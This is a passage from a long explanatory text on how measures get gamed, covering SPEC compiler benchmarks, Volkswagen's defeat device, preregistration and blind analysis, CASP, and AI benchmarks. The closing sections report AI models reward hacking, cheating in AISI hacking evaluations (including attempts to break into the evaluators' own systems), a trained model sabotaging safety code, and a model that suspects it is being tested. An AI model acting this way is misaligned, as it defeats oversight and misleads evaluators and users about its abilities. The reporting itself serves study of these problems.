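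- Does the technique recognise a benchmark by its name or other SPEC-specific information, contain parts of its code or data, or depend on information that could only have come from it? If so, it is a special.
- Does it speed up at least one independent, real-world piece of code by more than 1.75 per cent, comparing the median of ten runs with the technique switched on and ten with it off? If so, it is not a special.

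If both questions have the same answer, the committee has to use judgment. It considers, for example, whether real programs would ever meet the conditions that trigger the technique, and whether a community compiler, one that outside programmers help to maintain, has accepted it.

The requirement of one real program and 1.75 per cent is modest, and a determined company could presumably search a great deal of software for a program that passes. SPEC makes this harder by forbidding anyone to alter a program to resemble a benchmark and by requiring to see the source code. The rule also bases the argument on something engineers can measure, which they could not do with "narrow applicability".

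Scores alone can't show whether a compiler has improved generally or only on the benchmark. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* describes a test of two versions of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler, on three machines. Going from version 20 to version 22 raised scores on the new integer rate suite by between 4.0 and 6.5 per cent. Much of that came from a single encryption program, which ran 63 per cent faster on the Intel machine, almost 90 per cent faster on the AMD machine and 129 per cent faster on the NVIDIA one. The suite has 14 programs, so a 63 per cent gain on one of them raises the overall score by about 3.5 per cent. A benchmark special would have the same effect, but this may be a general improvement, and the site could not explain it. To find out, somebody would have to examine the compiler and try it on other encryption software.

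A fixed benchmark may also shape products even when nobody uses a specific trick to raise the score. *BenchmarkAnything* (2026) compares SPEC's 2017 suite with 272 newer workloads on simulated processors that could handle either two or eight instructions at a time. The typical gain from the wider design was about twofold in both sets, but 47 of the newer workloads gained more than the best SPEC program, which had a 2.5-fold gain. An engineer who tested designs only on SPEC would never see those larger gains. The paper suggests that decades of designing and checking chips on the same suites may have over-tuned them. That is plausible, but the comparison mainly shows that the suite covers too little, rather than how designers responded to it.

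### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators tested cars for exhaust emissions in a laboratory, on rollers, while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. The pattern, its length and the range of air temperatures were fixed. The driven wheels turned, but the driver had no reason to steer. On the road, people turn corners, climb hills, get stuck in traffic and drive for hours.

Volkswagen wrote software for its diesel cars that used these differences. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent the company in September 2015, the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. If the readings matched the official test, the engine ran on settings that the company called the "dyno calibration", after the dynamometer, as the rollers are known. With these settings, the equipment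 that removes nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, worked properly. At other times the software switched to a "road calibration", which made that equipment less effective.

Volkswagen had a financial reason to cheat on emissions tests. One type of equipment for reducing NOx burns extra fuel to clean itself, and another uses a fluid that the owner has to refill. When the company pleaded guilty in a US court in 2017, it admitted that its engineers could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the NOx limit and attract enough American buyers.

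The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, exposed this while studying how diesel cars built for America's strict limits performed on real roads. It wasn't looking for fraud, and part of its aim was to show European regulators that clean diesels were possible. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable analysers in the back of three cars and connected them to the exhaust pipes. They drove the cars on five routes in California, through cities, along motorways and up hills, and took one to Seattle and back.

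The legal limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that much, depending on the route, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, which showed that ordinary driving with this equipment did not in itself produce such high emissions. Both Volkswagens met the limit when California's regulator tested them on rollers.

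The university published its findings in May 2014, but the gap between laboratory and road emissions did not prove cheating. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions, and in December it recalled cars to fix them. Regulators tested the repaired cars and found only a small improvement. They then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it could explain the emissions, and in September 2015 the company admitted what the software did. The EPA's notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, which the agency said emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

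Test results can mislead even when the product cannot detect the test. Official fuel-consumption figures, for example, drifted away from what drivers achieved (see the section on watching for divergence). Detection is now a concern with AI models, which may behave differently when they detect signs of a test (see the section on measuring AI systems).

### Making the test harder to exploit

One remedy is to choose some of the test conditions at random after the maker has finished the design. Suppose reinforcing the passenger's side of a car costs the maker £6 million, and losing a good rating would cost it £10 million. If testers always strike the driver's side, leaving the passenger's side weak costs the maker nothing. If they toss a coin for each model, the expected loss from leaving it weak is £5 million, which is still less than the cost of reinforcing it. If they strike both sides, the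 £10 million loss is certain, so the maker will reinforce it. In general, random testing deters neglect only if the chance of testing the neglected condition, multiplied by the loss, is more than the saving.

Choosing the test side by coin toss is also unfair to individual models. Two cars with the same weak side could get opposite ratings, and buyers would think the cars differed. Testing both sides avoids this but requires twice as many crashes. IIHS reduces the burden by accepting makers' own data and video for cars that they expect to do well, and it runs occasional audit tests. This brings back some reliance on the maker's honesty, but a random audit can uncover a false report without making an honest maker's rating depend on luck.

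For computer benchmarks, the equivalent would be to change the input. Researchers at the University of Alberta made five extra inputs for the program xalancbmk and found that its execution differs greatly between them (*The Alberta Workloads for the SPEC CPU2017 Benchmark Suite*). SPEC has kept its inputs fixed and public but now more often uses several for each program, so a trick that works on one may fail on the rest. *SPEC CPU* (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains that SPEC has also increased the number of benchmarks from 43 to 52. With 14 programs in the integer rate suite instead of ten, a trick that once added 4 per cent to the score would add 2.8 per cent. But a score averaged over unlike inputs is less useful to an engineer trying to understand why a machine is fast or slow.

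SPEC wants every machine to do the same amount of work, so it can't simply run programs as people use them. In one engineering design program, the number of steps in one phase could vary by 30 per cent with the compiler or processor type, so the committee disabled that phase. The committee also removes code written for particular chips, which changed some programs so much that it had to leave them out. Two AI programs ended up spending 95 per cent of their time in one inefficient loop that real users would never run. Madhav and colleagues report similar trouble with video and standard encryption. The rules that make the suite fair therefore exclude some of the work that buyers of processors care about most.

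The programs that remain seem to have survived the changes fairly well. In *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026*, Al-Otoom and Madhav (2026) compared SPEC's versions with the originals. Most behaved much the same when they ran alone, with a few outliers. With 192 copies running at once, several of SPEC's versions were considerably more efficient than the originals, because SPEC had made them read and write files less. Al-Otoom and Madhav see this as support for SPEC's methods, though a buyer whose servers handle a lot of files might reasonably see it as a warning. Madhav is also the first author of the committee's own paper.

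Testing in normal use leaves much less for a maker to anticipate, but the results depend on the weather, the traffic and the driver. After the Volkswagen case, the EPA told car makers it would add its own driving tests, without saying what they would be. In September 2017, the European Union began requiring new car models to pass a road test with portable equipment. Because road results vary and portable instruments are less accurate, it at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which raised the amount permitted for a diesel car from 80 to 168 milligrams a kilometre. A maker could use much of this allowance without fraud, but a car that behaved like the Jetta could not pass. The EU later reduced the allowance.

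Rules on permitted tuning are attractive mainly because they leave a test as repeatable as before. American law already banned "defeat devices" when Volkswagen installed its software, with exceptions for needs such as protecting the engine from damage, and SPEC already had its rule too. Neither rule was much use until somebody had seen a discrepancy and could demand an explanation, and by then the products had been on sale for years. The penalty can also fall on the wrong people. Companies such as xFusion submitted results using a compiler that Intel supplied, and they may not have known what it contained.

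A programme can give up more repeatability when it is looking for a larger discrepancy. A road test that is accurate only to within a factor of two will catch a car that emits 15 times the limit. A test that imprecise could not detect a 4 per cent advantage in a processor score. Detecting that requires a nearly identical test on every machine and someone to inspect the compiler. Testers can still use a fixed test to rank both kinds of product, as long as they also run some trials under other conditions and have the authority to make the maker explain a large difference between the results.

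## Protecting research results with advance registration, blinding and hidden answers

Unlike car makers, who have to pass a test that somebody else designed, researchers usually design their own tests, run them and decide which results to report, so they can mislead themselves as well as others. Journals, employers and funders tend to judge the work by two proxies, treating a statistically significant result as a true finding and a long list of papers and citations as a contribution to knowledge.

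### Significance as a target

A result is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level if, with no real effect, chance would produce one at least that extreme no more than 5 per cent of the time. Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing and records 20 independent outcomes. Each has a 95 per cent chance of correctly showing no effect. The chance that all 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance of at least one false success. With five outcomes the chance is 23 per cent, and with 60 it is 95 per cent. (Real outcomes often overlap, as heart attacks and cardiac deaths do, and then these figures are somewhat too high.)

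If the company publishes only the successful outcome, every number in the paper may be correct, but readers who don't know about the other 19 have no reason to adjust for them. If they knew, they could require a stricter significance level of 0.25 per cent for each outcome, which would bring the overall chance of a false success back to about 5 per cent.

Researchers can also give themselves many chances to find an effect by analysing a single outcome in different ways. In *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015), 29 teams used the same football records to test whether referees show more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a significant correlation and nine did not. The median estimate was that dark-skinned players were 1.3 times as likely to get a red card, but estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction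 to a very strong effect. The teams criticised one another's methods and still could not agree on the best one.

These teams could contribute to the project regardless of what they found. A team that needed a significant result could have tried several of the same methods and kept one that produced it. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had themselves published a finding that noble-sounding German surnames help people's careers. The effect disappeared when another psychologist analysed their data in a way the two admit was better.

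### Papers and citations as a target

Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, used records of more than 120 million papers to look for signs of Goodhart's law in universities. Some of the changes they found are large:

| Quantity | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Average authors per paper | 1.41 (1900) | 4.51 (2014) |
| Average length in pages | 14.4 (1950) | 8.4 (2014) |
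| Share of papers that cite their authors' own work | 3.7% (1950) | 8.3% (2014) |
| Average papers in the first ten years of a career | 1.55 (careers begun in 1950) | 4.05 (careers begun in 2000) |
| Papers a year in top-quarter journals | 550,000 (1999) | 1,190,000 (2016) |

By 2016, just over half of all journal papers appeared in journals ranked in the top quarter, so publishing in one of them no longer distinguishes an author much. Citation counts also depend heavily on the subject. Among papers published in 2009, the median biology paper on microRNA had 47 citations after five years, while the median computer science paper on mesh networking had two.

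Fire and Guestrin conclude that these counts are no longer good measures. The trends fit that conclusion but have other possible causes. A gravitational-wave detector, for example, needs a thousand people, and there is no comparison group of researchers whose careers did not depend on counts. Fire and Guestrin also cite a study of more than 40,000 researchers by Fanelli and Larivière, who found that when credit for each paper was divided among its authors, the publication rate had not risen overall and had mostly fallen. Much of the growth in individual records may therefore come from listing more authors on each paper, which raises the counts without anybody writing more.

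A survey by Fong and Wilhite, also cited there, provides more direct evidence of pressure. From more than 12,000 responses, they found that researchers often credit people wrongly in papers and grant proposals. Most respondents disapproved of such manipulation, but many felt pressured to take part.

Reformers have proposed counts that adjust for the field or give more weight to the first and last authors, and some publishing staff want journals to replace the impact factor, an average, with the full spread of their citations. These changes fix particular faults, but people still end up chasing a number. Some institutions have gone further. In 2025 the CNRS, France's national research organisation, announced that it would stop paying for Web of Science, a commercial citation database, from January 2026 as part of a move away from judging researchers by such counts. Assessors will still need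 a way to compare candidates, and reading their work takes far longer than looking up a number.

### Registering a study in advance

A researcher who registers a study files a public, dated record of its main outcome, its design and who can take part. Ideally, the researcher files the record before collecting any data and includes the planned analysis. Readers can then compare the paper with the plan and see whether the outcome it emphasizes is the one the researcher set out to test. A 1997 US law created such a register for medical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov.

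Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large heart trials from before and after registration became the rule. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency, funded the trials, which tested drugs and dietary supplements. Investigators had registered all the later trials before publishing them, but none of the earlier ones.

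| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000, not registered | Published in 2000 or later, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The success rate fell from 57 to 8 per cent. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, investigators reported a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. If they had been free to present that as the main result, up to 14 of the 25 trials (56 per cent) could have counted as successes, about the same as the old rate. (The early trial that found harm was the arrhythmia trial described in the section on choosing a measure.)

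That is suggestive, but Kaplan and Irvin decline to say that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. NHLBI staff had also become more involved in running the trials, and the agency may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out the explanation that later trials compared drugs with more effective alternatives, because about 60 per cent of trials used a placebo in both periods.

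Their list of trials suggests two more reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had started before 2000, so many investigators probably registered them when they were well under way. About ten of the 17 early successes were on surrogates such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which the later trials used much less. This change in outcomes can't explain the whole drop, because the success rate among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events still fell from roughly 7 in 14 to 1 in 21.

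Low success rates are common in very large trials generally. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials, of which 33 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Registration probably explains part of the change at the NHLBI, but these data aren't enough to determine how much.

### Accepting a paper before its results exist

Registration does nothing about a journal that prefers positive results. A Registered Report does, because the journal makes its decision first:

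1. The researchers send the journal their question, methods and planned analysis.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan while the researchers can still change it.
3. The journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.
4. The researchers carry out the study and report it, with any unplanned analyses labelled as such.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested a hypothesis. The ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis in 96 per cent of cases, and the Registered Reports did so in 44 per cent.

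The 96 per cent is hard to believe even without the comparison. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If a share π of hypotheses are true and researchers test at the 5 per cent level, the expected share of positive results is

π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05.

Even if every hypothesis were true, getting positive results 96 per cent of the time would require a statistical power of 96 per cent. But Scheel points out in *Positive result rates in psychology* that power in the field is notoriously low, so many negative results must have gone unreported or been turned into positive ones. With a power of 90 per cent, the Registered Reports' rate of 44 per cent would mean that about 46 per cent of the hypotheses were true, which seems much more plausible for research whose outcome is uncertain.

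The gap between 96 and 44 per cent still overstates the effect of the format. Researchers chose the format themselves, and it appeals most to those who expect a negative result or want to repeat a finding they doubt. *Registered Reports*, an early statement of the idea, presented it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives for such work. Hypotheses in Registered Reports may therefore be false more often than those in ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues suggest only that less publication bias and fewer false positives plausibly explain part of the gap. A fairer test would assign similar studies to the two formats at random.

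### Hiding the answer from the people who calculate it

Physicists often know roughly what answer to expect, from theory or from earlier experiments. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a common mistake. If a result disagrees with expectation, the experimenter looks for a bug, probably finds one, and goes on fixing bugs until the result agrees. The experimenter then stops looking, although there may be just as many bugs left that push the result the other way.

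A second route to bias is the choice of which data to keep. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, explains that a range of cut-off values may be equally defensible, but each gives a slightly different result. Someone who can see the result while choosing may drift towards the expected one. Roodman gives an example in which 14 measurements of the same ratio of particle lifetimes agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5 per cent of the time. No single measurement looked wrong. The example is a reason for concern more than proof, since a suspicious case is easier to find if one looks through many sets of results.

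In a blind analysis, the team fixes its method before it can see the answer. The physicist Frank Dunnington did this in the early 1930s when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His calculation depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle near 340 degrees, and measured it exactly only after finishing everything else. In a passage quoted in UBC's *Blind Analyses*, Dunnington warned that it is easy "to unconsciously work toward a certain value".

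Modern teams usually let a computer keep the secret. For a precise measurement, the program can show

displayed value = ±1 × real value + C,

where it has chosen both the sign and the constant C at random. Suppose the real value is 20, the sign is negative and C is 50, so the screen shows 30. If a correction raises the real value to 22, the screen shows 28. The team can see that the correction matters and by how much, but not whether it brings the result closer to what they expected. In a search for a rare event, the team instead hides all the data in the region where the event would appear, and opens this "box" when it has settled the selection rules and the estimate of false alarms.

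In an elaborate recent example, physicists at Fermilab, an American laboratory, measured the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron. An earlier experiment had disagreed with theory, so many people had a stake in the answer. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, describe two layers of blinding, which hid the result from the analysts. The experiment's main clock ran at a secret speed within a range of 50 parts per million. Five teams analysed the data independently, each with its own additional unknown offset, so they could not steer towards one another's results. They switched to a shared secret offset only after their analyses were finished and reviewed. The final uncertainty was 0.127 parts per million, about 400 times smaller than the range of possible clock speeds.

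A team can find faults in its data while the results are still hidden from it. The Dark Energy Survey measures how matter is spread through the universe, partly from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) describes three levels of hiding, each with tests the data had to pass before that level was removed. At the last level several tests failed, and the failures involved one of six groups of nearer galaxies. The team reviewed most of its software, could not find the cause, and dropped that group before looking at the answer. If it had dropped the group afterwards, outsiders would have had good reason to wonder whether the answer had influenced the decision. The team later checked and found that dropping the group had made almost no difference to the result.

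Hiding the answer has drawbacks, and physicists disagree about whether it is worthwhile. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) notes that a blind analysis usually takes longer. *Status of the S₈ Tension* (2026) reports that scientists on a similar galaxy survey, KiDS, altered their catalogue so thoroughly that they had trouble diagnosing subtle errors. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that the method has little place in physics, because there is surprisingly little evidence of the bias it is meant to prevent.

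That objection has some merit, since nobody seems to have run the experiment of giving the same data to blinded and unblinded teams. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who want other sciences to adopt blind analysis, agree that researchers should test how well it works. The case for blind analysis is strongest where people expect a particular answer and the method leaves them many choices, but it is hard to apply in some of those cases. Physicists looking for an unknown particle, for example, don't know which region of the data to hide, but they can settle the method on a small part of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest.

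### Predicting structures that nobody has published

A team doing a blind analysis holds the answer but can't see it, while entrants in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) contest don't have the answer at all. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and since 1994 scientists have met every two years to compare methods of predicting that shape from the chain.

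Under the procedure in CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026), laboratories about to determine a structure tell the organisers before making it public. The organisers release the chain's sequence, and entrants submit their predictions by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structure. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge. Entrants who don't describe their method can't speak at the conference.

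This makes it very difficult to tune a method to the test. When a system called AlphaFold2 predicted many single proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them in 2020, other scientists did not have to wonder whether its makers had picked favourable examples. The contest has exposed exaggeration too. Some researchers claimed that deep learning, the kind of AI behind AlphaFold2, had also solved the structures of RNA and DNA. At the 2024 contest it usually did no better on them than older methods, and both did badly without a similar known structure to work from. (Some developers of AI benchmarks hide their test questions for the same reason; see the next section.)

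The 2024 contest drew 110 research groups and more than 128,000 submissions, according to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*. Accuracy on single proteins had barely improved since 2022, probably because predictions already matched the experimental structures to within experimental error. Some predictions were accurate enough to reveal small mistakes in the experimental structures. A higher score may then just mean a closer match to those mistakes, so the organisers chose harder problems for 2026, such as antibodies bound to their targets.

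The first results from that round came out at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects among their answers. The report gives rankings but no accuracies, and a team can come first in a category where everyone does poorly. In 2024 one group did impressively well on antibody complexes by the field's standards, yet scores were poor on three of the eight targets.

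Entrants can also submit more than one prediction for each target, which brings back a small version of the problem of 20 outcomes. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* found that the leading groups were further ahead when assessors counted each group's best prediction than when they counted only its first. The ranking by first predictions is more useful to a biologist who needs one structure and has no experiment to check it against.

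### Poor questions and unplanned discoveries

A researcher can register a study, hide the answer and report everything faithfully, and still ask the wrong question. In one of the two successes among Kaplan and Irvin's registered trials, treatment slowed the thickening of an artery wall in people with diabetes. But there was no difference in deaths or cardiovascular events, and the treated patients had significantly more adverse events. The investigators had met their registered target, but it was a surrogate. Reviewers of a Registered Report can at least object to such a target before recruitment begins.

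None of these procedures would stop someone from inventing data, and a mistake in the plan will remain if everyone follows the plan. They also do little to stop researchers from inflating their paper counts, because a researcher can register one study as four.

The most common complaint is that fixing the method in advance discourages exploration. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* argues similarly that physicists often learn of unknown errors only during the analysis, and that surprises may appear only after unblinding. Defenders usually reply that researchers can still explore as long as they say so. *Initial evidence of research quality of registered reports* (2021) lists the separation of planned from unplanned work as one advantage of registered reports. MacCoun and Perlmutter add that blinding can itself reveal unexpected patterns, because people can't dismiss them for giving the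 wrong answer.

*Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* describes an unwritten rule among physicists that nobody changes an analysis after seeing the answer unless it would be stupid not to. A change would be justified, for example, if every candidate event in a dark matter search occurred at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month.

The reply is a better answer to the complaint about freedom than to the one about time. Writing a plan, waiting for reviewers and building a system to hide the answer can all delay a project, and the delay is probably not worth it for a quick look at a new instrument. When data are plentiful, a team can explore one half freely, then fix the method and test whatever it finds on the other half. The random error in that test will be about 1.4 times as large as with all the data, which is less of a problem for a survey of millions of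 galaxies than for a trial with 60 patients.

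## Measuring AI systems with benchmarks and training rewards

Machine-learning researchers have divided their data in much this way for decades. They fit a model to training data, then score it on a test set that the model should never have seen. One result on a shared test set, or benchmark, can redirect a field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes a speech benchmark that the US defence research agency ran in 1987, on which the best AI did no better than simple statistical methods. That result helped cause a long funding shortage. Interest returned in 2012, when a neural network easily beat its rivals at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark.

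AI companies rank finished models by benchmark score and train models by reward. In reward training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A training run can score and record millions of attempts, whereas a pump maker might test 100 prototypes. Probably no other branch of engineering optimises as hard for its measures or documents the results as well.

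### Leaked questions and lucky versions

Language models are trained on text that comes largely from the public web, where many benchmarks and their answers also appear. When test items get into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 55 per cent of a benchmark's problems unaided and has also memorised a fifth of the answers. It will score about 64 per cent (20 per cent from memory, plus 55 per cent of the remaining 80) and rank above a better model that can solve 60 per cent but has memorised nothing. If both had memorised the same fifth, the better model would still lead, by 68 per cent to 64.

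Test scores can also be inflated even when no questions have leaked, because developers score many versions of a model on the same test set and keep the best. With 500 questions and a true success rate of 80 per cent, the standard error of a score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. If chance errors were independent between versions, the highest score among 20 equally good versions would be 3.3 points too high on average. The real excess is usually smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

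### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found companies doing this on what was then the most influential public ranking of AI models. A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank players of games. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its estimated chance of winning a vote, ignoring ties, is

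1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 50 points therefore means winning about 57 per cent of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent.

Visitors bring new questions every day, so nobody can memorise the test. But the organisers let a few companies enter many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues traced 27 private versions to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, ten to Google, and none to academic laboratories.

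To measure the effect of luck on scores, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one of their own small models. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the gap, but a company that can discard the lower score benefits from such gaps every time. If 27 identical models had errors that large, the highest score would be a little over 20 points too high on average. Models that receive more votes have smaller errors. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

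Companies normally choose among different versions, so part of the gain is real. Two such versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and visitors may well have preferred the second for good reasons. Users benefit if the company releases that version, but Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that the public could use the version it ranked.

Private versions also collect visitors' requests, which a company can use for training. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on data mixtures with different shares from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test closely matched to the Arena from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but the model gained little on other tasks. This uneven improvement is better evidence of proxy failure than the private testing is.

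Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would reveal the other 26 attempts to readers, much as registering drug trials reveals those whose results go unpublished.

### Why rankings can outlast scores

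Contrary to this reasoning, the older image benchmarks seem to have remained useful after a decade of competition. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and three colleagues collected new pictures for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of smaller pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new pictures was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in much the same order as before. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and that repeated use of the old test sets had done little damage.

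In a Quanta Magazine interview about his new book on benchmarks, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He trusts the rankings that benchmarks produce more than the scores. An accuracy of 76 per cent depends on the pictures in the benchmark and may not hold for others. A ranking can stay the same when the pictures change, as long as the change affects all the models in roughly the same way. In terms of M = G + discrepancy, a discrepancy that every model shares cancels out in a comparison between two models.

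That condition was easier to meet when everybody trained on the same ImageNet pictures. Companies that make language models choose their own training data and rarely disclose it, so one model may have seen the test while another has not. Even without a leak, one company may have trained its model more on the kind of task in the test. Hardt, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner argued in 2024 that such training can explain why one family of models seems better than another, and proposed giving every model the same training on the task before testing it. This restores the condition, but only people who can retrain the models can do it. Chatbot Arena also broke the condition by giving one company 27 attempts and others one.

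### The coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether AI could do a programmer's work. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real fault in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, then writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experienced engineers had removed flawed tasks from an earlier version.

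OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on this coding benchmark 18 months after releasing it. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. Engineers audited 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's older models had not reliably solved, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Many had hidden tests that rejected correct fixes, for instance for not using a function name that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16 per cent of the benchmark, so even a very good model might not score much above 84 per cent without inside knowledge of the tests.

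The models already knew some of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out, which it had learned about from the project's release notes. OpenAI then tried to get models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to reveal the answers, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but nobody knows by how much for any given model, so a score of 80 per cent can't simply be corrected.

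OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In eight months the best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, about 512 tasks are sound, so the top model, which passed 587, must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass. Where the tests are stricter, a model may have guessed or remembered what they required.

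OpenAI asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specially for testing AI, instead of tasks taken from public projects, but it did not name another replacement. The problem is probably not limited to coding. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

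### Earning the reward without doing the task

Training rewards shape a model's behaviour directly, and reward hacking occurs when a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing what the designers intended. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the points as the reward because they expected a high score to mean a well-run race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players did. Points had been a reasonable measure of how well humans raced because human players wanted to finish.

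How often language models cheat depends heavily on the task. METR reported in June 2025 that o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, cheated in about 30 per cent of its attempts at one set of research tasks and in less than 1 per cent at a larger and more varied set. METR suspected that the difference was partly because the model could read the whole scoring program in the first set.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its hacking exercises. Models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system, under rules limiting their methods. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes broke the rules, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the software that ran the exercise. In one exercise that a setup mistake had made impossible,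 the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems.

More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than weaker ones, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter a good deal. Its monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat, so the true rates are probably higher than measured. When AISI asked the models about their behaviour afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. AISI reads the records of its tests by hand before publishing a score. A tester who checked only whether the model had found the string would have counted some of the cheating attempts as successes.

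AISI tested finished models, so its results don't show how cheating during training affects a model. Researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on that in November 2025. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In one, it tried to sabotage code for a safety research project 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks, the experiment shows that such side effects are possible but provides little evidence of how common they are.

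### When a model suspects a test

AISI's pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, gave another reason to be careful with scores. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend.

The 96 per cent figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, since it could consider that possibility without acting on it. But people run such tests to predict what a model will do when nobody is testing it. If it suspects a test almost every time, the results mainly show how it behaves when it suspects one. Volkswagen's regulators had a similar gap in their evidence, but they could fill it by driving the cars on a road.

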